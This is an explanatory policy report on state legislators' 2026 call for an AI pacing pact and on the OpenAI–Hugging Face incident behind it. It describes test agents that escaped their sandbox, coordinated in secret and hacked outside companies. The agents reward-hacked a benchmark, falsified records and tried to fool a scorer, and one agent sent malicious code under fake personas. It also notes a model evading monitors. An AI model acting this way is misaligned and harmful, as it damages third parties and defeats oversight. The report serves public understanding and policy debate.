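# The September 2026 call by state lawmakers for an AI safety pact

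## What the legislators asked for

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on every company that trains the most advanced AI to agree with its competitors on how fast to develop it. The five had sponsored their states' safety laws for such companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", or MAP Framework, that outsiders could check. The one-page statement is not binding. It followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and came eight days after an outside review of that incident.

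The legislators used the industry's vocabulary without defining it. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model's capabilities are everything it can do, intended or not. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. The broadcaster WLRN stressed in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) that agents need no human supervision while they work. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and also the research that aims at this. Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that misalignment can stay hidden until a system gets more autonomy or capability. The legislators' request rests on the possibility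 that a lab will learn how to make its next model more capable well before it learns how to align it.

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast companies develop or release more capable models. It includes slowing down but need not mean stopping. Definitions vary slightly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created within a jurisdiction, which suggests that a government would do the moderating. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, defines such agreements as coordinated commitments among labs to slow capability development until safety research catches up. The MAP Framework would be an agreement of this kind.

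### The statement, clause by clause

Bores and colleagues opened by citing recent reports of agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these incidents a "warning shot", meaning a failure that does limited damage and shows that a worse one could follow. They did not name any company or report. In a press release issued in California, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener's office tied the call to new accounts of how OpenAI's agents got round safeguards, coordinated over an unauthorised message board and compromised Hugging Face. The release also mentioned OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

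The accounts most probably came from a review that the research organisations Redwood Research and METR published on 26 August. Ten members of the US House of Representatives relied on the same review when they wrote to congressional leaders on 15 September, and they too spoke of "warning shots", as reported in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They added that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins by their own agents. The state legislators concluded from such incidents that if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue, much of the digital infrastructure that society runs on is at risk. They did not estimate how likely that is.

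The legislators' boldest claim was that coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", meaning one caused by building highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety. They offered no argument for "only". The usual argument, which Nolan summarised in reporting on lab employees' fears, is that a company that slows down alone risks ceding ground to less cautious rivals, so its restraint adds little safety. That supports some kind of coordination, but not necessarily a pact between companies, since a law binding every lab or a treaty would serve the same purpose. The legislators' wording is loose enough to cover all three. If only pacing can prevent a catastrophe, then measures in the legislators' own statutes, such as the risk assessments, incident reports and audits that the Illinois law relies on, cannot do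 so by themselves.

In a single sentence, the legislators called for "all frontier AI laboratories" to "immediately" establish a framework that the labs negotiate jointly and third parties can independently verify. They justified leaving the terms to the labs by citing the labs' technical expertise and moral responsibility. The expertise is hard to dispute, since nobody outside these companies knows as well what their next training run will involve. But the companies would be writing their own restrictions, and could agree on terms that hardly slow them down.

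The legislators wanted the labs to work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the "breakneck pace" of the capability race. Taken literally, this condition compares two speeds. If a pact slowed capabilities, safety research might be advancing faster than they were within months, even with as large a backlog of unsolved safety problems as before. Wiener's office paraphrased the condition as "until safety research catches up", which compares how far each has advanced and is probably closer to what the signers wanted. Neither version includes a measure, and "demonstrably" leaves open who must demonstrate the progress and to whom.

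In the closing paragraph, the legislators said the framework would not replace "robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. This mattered because a company that belongs to a voluntary pact can point to it when arguing that a law is unnecessary. They turned to the companies anyway because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments were then acting. Congress was indeed moving slowly. WLRN reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI legislation could not be rushed. The bills then before the House to regulate frontier labs dated only from July. Even the newest of the signers' state laws, in Illinois, would not take effect until the following January, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address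 catastrophic risks*.

The legislators left nearly everything else about the pact open. They did not say which companies count as frontier labs, or whether the pact would cover only American firms or their Chinese competitors as well. They also did not say what members would limit. A month earlier, AI Futures Project alone had proposed a temporary halt to improving frontier models, a minimum share of computing power for serving outside customers, a rule that only models about nine months old may assist in AI research, and a cap on risk as estimated by outside assessors. These measures would constrain different companies at different times.

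The legislators described the verifiers only as "third parties", which could mean nonprofit evaluators, audit firms or public agencies. They proposed no penalty for a lab that breaks the terms and no rule for one that withdraws. They used the word "immediately" twice but set no date for talks to begin or end, and they named nobody to convene them. They also did not address competition law, although Holland & Knight warn that such a pact can look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

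### Dates, signatures and one altered word

Accounts of the call differ on its date and on the number of people behind it. The statement is dated Thursday 3 September, as is the New York press release that reproduced it, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026), from Gounardes, Bores and colleagues. Wiener's office publicised the statement in California on Friday 4 September, and news reports such as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) dated the call to that day. The headline phrases "slow down" and "safety pact" come from the press offices and do not appear in the statement.

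Five people signed: Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. The New York and Illinois signers included a sponsor from each chamber of the state's legislature, while Wiener was the only signer from California. The Californian release named one legislator from each state in its headline, Bores, Didech and Wiener, and mentioned the other two further down. KTVU then wrote of "three lawmakers" and a "trio".

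A more important difference is that Bores and colleagues asked for a framework that is "independently verifiable", while Wiener's office wrote "independently verified", which KTVU repeated. Terms are verifiable if an outsider with suitable access could establish whether a lab keeps them, but they are verified only when somebody has that access and uses it. Suppose the labs adopted one of AI Futures Project's figures and promised to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors could check that against a lab's records, whereas nobody could check a promise to proceed with care. But the labs could keep their records closed and still truthfully call the 70% promise verifiable. To meet the press release's wording, they would have to choose inspectors and give them access.

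The signed text is authoritative, and it sets the weaker requirement. Its signers may well have assumed that actual checking would take place. Two of them, Didech and Edly-Allen, had just passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers. Still, that one adjective would allow a company to comply with minimal effort.

All five signers were Democrats in office, and two had sought seats in Congress that year. Wiener, a state senator, was campaigning for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported the campaign's launch the previous October. In the June primary, Wiener took about 41% of the preliminary vote, against 29% for San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan (Rodríguez, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, 2026). Wiener won the seat two months after the statement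 (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026).

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly first elected in 2022, had already lost the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District to Micah Lasher, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The Cornell Daily Sun's *Alex Bores '13 Falls Short in Manhattan Primary Turned AI Battleground* (2026) puts spending on the race by political action committees with an interest in AI at $26 million.

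The other three held state office and, as far as the public record shows, did not seek higher office that year. Gounardes represented the 26th District in the New York State Senate. His term ran to 1 January 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Andrew S. Gounardes*, so the seat was up for election in November. Didech had sat in the Illinois House since January 2019, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Daniel Didech (D)*, and was running for re-election. Edly-Allen's term in the Illinois Senate lasts until January 2029, according to Ballotpedia's *Mary Edly-Allen*, so she was not up for election in 2026. It is fair to consider Wiener's campaign when reading the statement, but electoral motives explain less about the other three.

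### The employees' letter of July

People in the AI industry were by then already using the word "pacing" themselves. On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Reports give different totals because the list of signatories kept growing. The letter's website at one point showed 1,171 names, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave 1,324. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories worked at nearly a dozen firms. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki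 and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

The employees' reasoning starts from the automation of AI research, which leading companies believe they may be close to achieving. This could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which speed up the next round. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need the option to buy time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone together. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

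They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to some signatories and told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi attributed the long list of names to this restraint, which let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether the time to act has come.

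The letter's signers disagreed. The Decoder quoted from their personal comments on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. The letter left the mechanisms undefined, as the Center for American Progress observed, and so did the legislators five weeks later.

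The two requests otherwise differ a good deal. The employees addressed the US government and wanted an international effort, while the legislators addressed the companies and mentioned governments mainly to say that governments' work should continue. The employees were concerned specifically with automated AI development, while the legislators wrote about frontier development as a whole. The largest difference is timing. Amodei or Pachocki could sign the July letter without delaying the next training run, but a lab that joined a MAP Framework with any force would have to accept a limit immediately.

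If the employees were right in July that the tools for pacing did not exist, then the legislators were asking in September for an agreement that nobody yet knew how to run. They could reply that crude limits need less preparation than fine ones. AI Futures Project said in August that the US government could already make American companies pace their work with little set-up time, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. But it was proposing a legal mandate that the government could enforce, whereas a pact between rivals has only the powers that the rivals write into it.

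The other reply is that the labs could build the tools while they negotiate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had made a similar suggestion in a comment on the July letter. He wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

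## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The legislators' demand for immediate action rests largely on one failure at OpenAI. By September the public knew far more about that failure than when the employees published their letter. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a routine test of how well its models could attack software. Hundreds of the agents taking the test escaped the closed environment OpenAI had built and joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

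### From the first signs to disclosure

In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task required files from the internet tried and failed to get round a block on internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking any other agent for a missing file. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate, but other agents found such notes and wrote more. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time.

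On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents taking a cybersecurity test. Responders found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity took an internal service offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff had seen the agents' messages at least twice, but the people who decided whether to continue did not learn of them.

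On 8 July OpenAI started a new round of tests with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents in unsanctioned contact with one another by 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

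The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running their own code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and internal messaging. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

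Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system and said the company had found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, an alarm about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in a day later. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed this delay of about a week first among the main findings and noted that another such breach could hit a bank or a hospital.

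### Cheating on a test

The agents were apparently trying to get a better test score. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, 30 to 40% by its creators' estimate. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get.

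In July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test never checked how an agent had reached its answer.

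AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that training had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common as the run went on. OpenAI may therefore have taught the model some of the habits it showed in July.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, but at the height of the attack more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified entries. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human overseers.

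Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warned that the model could have made mistakes or even misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the scorer, but its analysis drew partly on their work, so the two are not fully independent.

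### Why the call came in September

Most of this was unknown when the employees published their letter on 28 July. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and the two reports of 26 August revealed how many agents had cooperated and how many warnings OpenAI had missed. Hundreds of agents that divide up work over several days, unnoticed by the company running them, are harder to dismiss as a kind of software bug than a single model that finds an unforeseen shortcut.

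OpenAI was also about to release a more capable model, Astra. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's critical threshold. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

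OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date on the legislators' statement. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the model in publicising the call. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident and that its safeguards made the model safe enough to release. According to the technical report, agents running on a different internal model from the same family had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network on 19 July.

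### Where the three behaviours came from

The Hugging Face incident accounts for the cheating on tests that Bores and colleagues cited, and for one of the hacked companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three more hacked organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its Claude models had got into these organisations' systems. The two organisations it had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

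Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. This reasoning is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, which recognised that its target was probably real and kept attacking.

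The legislators' mention of agents trying to trick people into installing malicious software almost certainly refers to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, including 10 in which agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. It also emailed developers, in some cases with malicious downloads, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world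 harm and could not say how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

This behaviour differs from what happened at OpenAI, where one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and another objected that this went too far. The setting also differs because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. A pact between companies might delay models like Mythos 5, but it would not govern how a government institute tests them.

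### Slower development or better containment

All these incidents happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, which limits what they imply about products on sale. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers' models use, and found that attempts to compromise other systems could become more than a hundred times rarer. This result comes from the company's own tests after the fact, and it depends on the safeguards staying in place. OpenAI reported on 1 September that in a later simulation without them, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests.

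The legislators, however, were concerned with how labs develop models, and missing safeguards are less of an excuse during development. Labs remove safeguards on purpose because they need to know the most a model can do. Some research models never become products, so they may never get a product's protections. If a lab cannot contain such a model during a planned test, the public is exposed to it even if the lab never sells it.

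OpenAI's late detection also supports the legislators' worry about control, but it points to a fairly simple remedy. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, had argued for this kind of remedy in July, saying in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the infrastructure and controls around them. The alarm of 27 June shows the limits of that view, since the tool worked but the staff let the run continue.

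A better argument for slowing down is that safeguards go out of date. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as capabilities advanced. Monitoring may also go out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitors that might have stopped the July attack could therefore be less reliable with later models. If labs have to rebuild their safeguards for each generation of models, the time between generations matters, and better containment of today's models does not lengthen it.

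GPT-5.6 Sol made frequent attempts on the forbidden targets in the simulation, but Astra made none. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, although Anthropic cautioned against concluding much from three cases. More capable models had not become worse behaved in these respects, so the incidents do not show that alignment was steadily falling behind.

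OpenAI held back some of its training while it tightened its controls, and wrote on 26 August that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks could include "pacing capabilities when needed". The incident is a good reason to make larger training runs conditional on proven containment. It is weaker evidence for a pact, because OpenAI traced the failure to its own training, tests and monitoring, not to pressure from competitors. One lab can fix those things alone if it is willing to accept the delay while its rivals carry on.

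## The three state laws and what they cannot do

A lab might accept such a delay more readily if a law imposed it on every lab at once. The five signers of the September statement had sponsored the first three U.S. state laws on frontier labs, but those laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them lets a state delay a training run, and only California's was in force when the signers appealed to the companies.

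### What the laws require

California's law came first and was the template for the others. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a law on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the burden falls on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

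A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten matters, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets round oversight. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model it deploys, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to outsiders. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have had to publish a report on it. A large developer sends a confidential summary of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

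All three laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Capitol News Illinois (2026) gave the property threshold as $1 million, which would make the laws much broader, since an ordinary corporate break-in can cost that much.

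The governor signed New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores and Gounardes, on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's closely, often word for word, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Older descriptions of the act can be out of date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, describes a duty to audit safety protocols that the amended act does not contain.

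The main addition in Illinois is a compulsory outside audit. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Under the bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

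The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures but cannot reject a framework as too weak. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
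| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
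| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

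Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but all three laws reserve these penalties for large developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up to more. A company that expects to gain commercially from an early release is unlikely to delay it for fear of such a fine.

In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so an outside group cannot take a company to court for violating it.

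### The Hugging Face incident under the three laws

If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July 2026, when an alarm on its own network prompted its investigation, California's 15-day limit ended on 3 August. The 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois would have ended on 22 July, but neither law was yet in force. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, so it could reasonably argue that each deadline fell a day later. The difference hardly matters, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

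Starting the reporting period earlier would matter more. Responders at OpenAI found the agents' improvised message board on 27 June. If that discovery had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before the main intrusion began. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. A faster deadline might therefore have brought in a regulator in time, but only if the law treated the early signs as reportable.

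The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in essentially the same way, and most of the definition does not fit what happened:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. The agents took private data and code from Hugging Face, but nobody reported an injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, the known damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
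- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result. OpenAI arguably did lose control, again without any injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the clause on deception leaves room for argument. Some agents had falsified records, and OpenAI had never authorised the message board. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may or may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Getting round a block on internet access breaches a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The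 clause also requires increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real company could meet that requirement, but a regulator would have to argue the point.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought it "far from clear" that the breach triggered any duty to report. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services was more definite, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, as Mission Local reported. The two reports that revealed the falsified records and the full extent of the agents' cooperation came out sixteen days later, and they strengthened the evidence for applying the deception clause.

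The narrow definition was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments in 2025 limited some of SB 53's categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting every odd test result, but it also excludes most of the low-damage failures that Bores and colleagues later called warning shots. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws would not have covered this incident either, despite their shorter deadlines.

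Even a report under SB 53 would have told the public little, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They instead provide for annual summaries of anonymised, combined details, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public learned about the incident from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* linked the request to the gap the incident had exposed. Fortune (2026) reported an expert's doubts about the company's motives. The doubts are reasonable because new reporting duties cost a large company relatively little and may burden a smaller competitor more. A wider definition of incidents would still close the gap, regardless of OpenAI's motives.

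### No power over the pace of development

None of the three statutes authorises an official to delay a training run, limit the computing power a lab uses, cap how fast capabilities grow, or block the release of a model because it is too dangerous. The closest rules are the registration requirements in New York and Illinois, where a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs.

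The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, along with any other information the state requires on the form. Although this resembles a licence on paper, neither law lets the state refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's office may also write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. This authority could bring the office more information about a lab's plans, but it is hard to read as a power to change them.

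The frameworks could slow development, but only if the companies want them to. Suppose a lab commits in its framework to stop training any model that passes some danger threshold until it has certain safeguards. The lab must comply with its own framework, so a state attorney general could seek a penalty if it kept training. However, the lab can change the framework first and publish the new version with a justification up to 30 days later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made this objection before the other two laws took their final form. The advocacy group also noted that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing on catastrophic risk, and its rivals would have no legal duty to do more.

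The state laws could therefore play a modest role in a pact. If the labs agreed on limits and each copied them into its published framework, breaking those limits would violate the law in any state where the framework rules apply. From 2028, auditors in Illinois would also have to check compliance. A lab could still leave the pact by amending its framework, but it would have to do so publicly and give a reason. The September statement did not propose this arrangement, which would work only for limits meant to reduce catastrophic risk, because the laws describe a framework as a set of measures against that risk.

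The signers had tried to pass stronger laws. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went well beyond transparency. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 53 with that bill, which required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, set more rigid testing rules and imposed strict liability, under which a developer could have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. The deal with the governor removed that ban.

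*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026: the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already did became law. The legislators did not mention this history in September, but it makes their appeal to companies easier to understand, because governors had been unwilling to impose the limits they wanted. Companies may be harder to persuade, though, since they have even less reason than governors to accept limits they dislike.

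A ban on risky releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during internal testing. A law aimed at this danger would have to cover development inside the company, and even the original RAISE Act's ban on releases did not. Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, presented it as a middle course at its signing in July. According to the Daily Herald, Didech said that governments had neither outlawed cars, electricity and air travel nor left them alone, but had set up protections that let people trust them. The September call, which asked companies to control the pace of development, went further than the Illinois law.

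### What states did after the incident

State attorneys general reacted before the legislators did, using powers that do not depend on the frontier laws. In early August, Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15, including those of Texas, Florida, Pennsylvania and Alabama, in writing to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve all relevant records, to ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing, and to stop all tests of the kind that had led to the hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way.

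That last request came closer to a pause than anything in the three frontier laws. It was narrower than the legislators' request, since it named one company and one kind of testing, and it gave a condition for starting again. OpenAI could at least demonstrate that it had met that condition, whereas the legislators' condition, that safety research overtake the race, depended on a whole field. But the attorneys general were asking, not ordering, and none of them came from California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI already faced another inquiry by a group of state attorneys general, with which it said it was cooperating. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that inquiry in June, before the Hugging Face incident.

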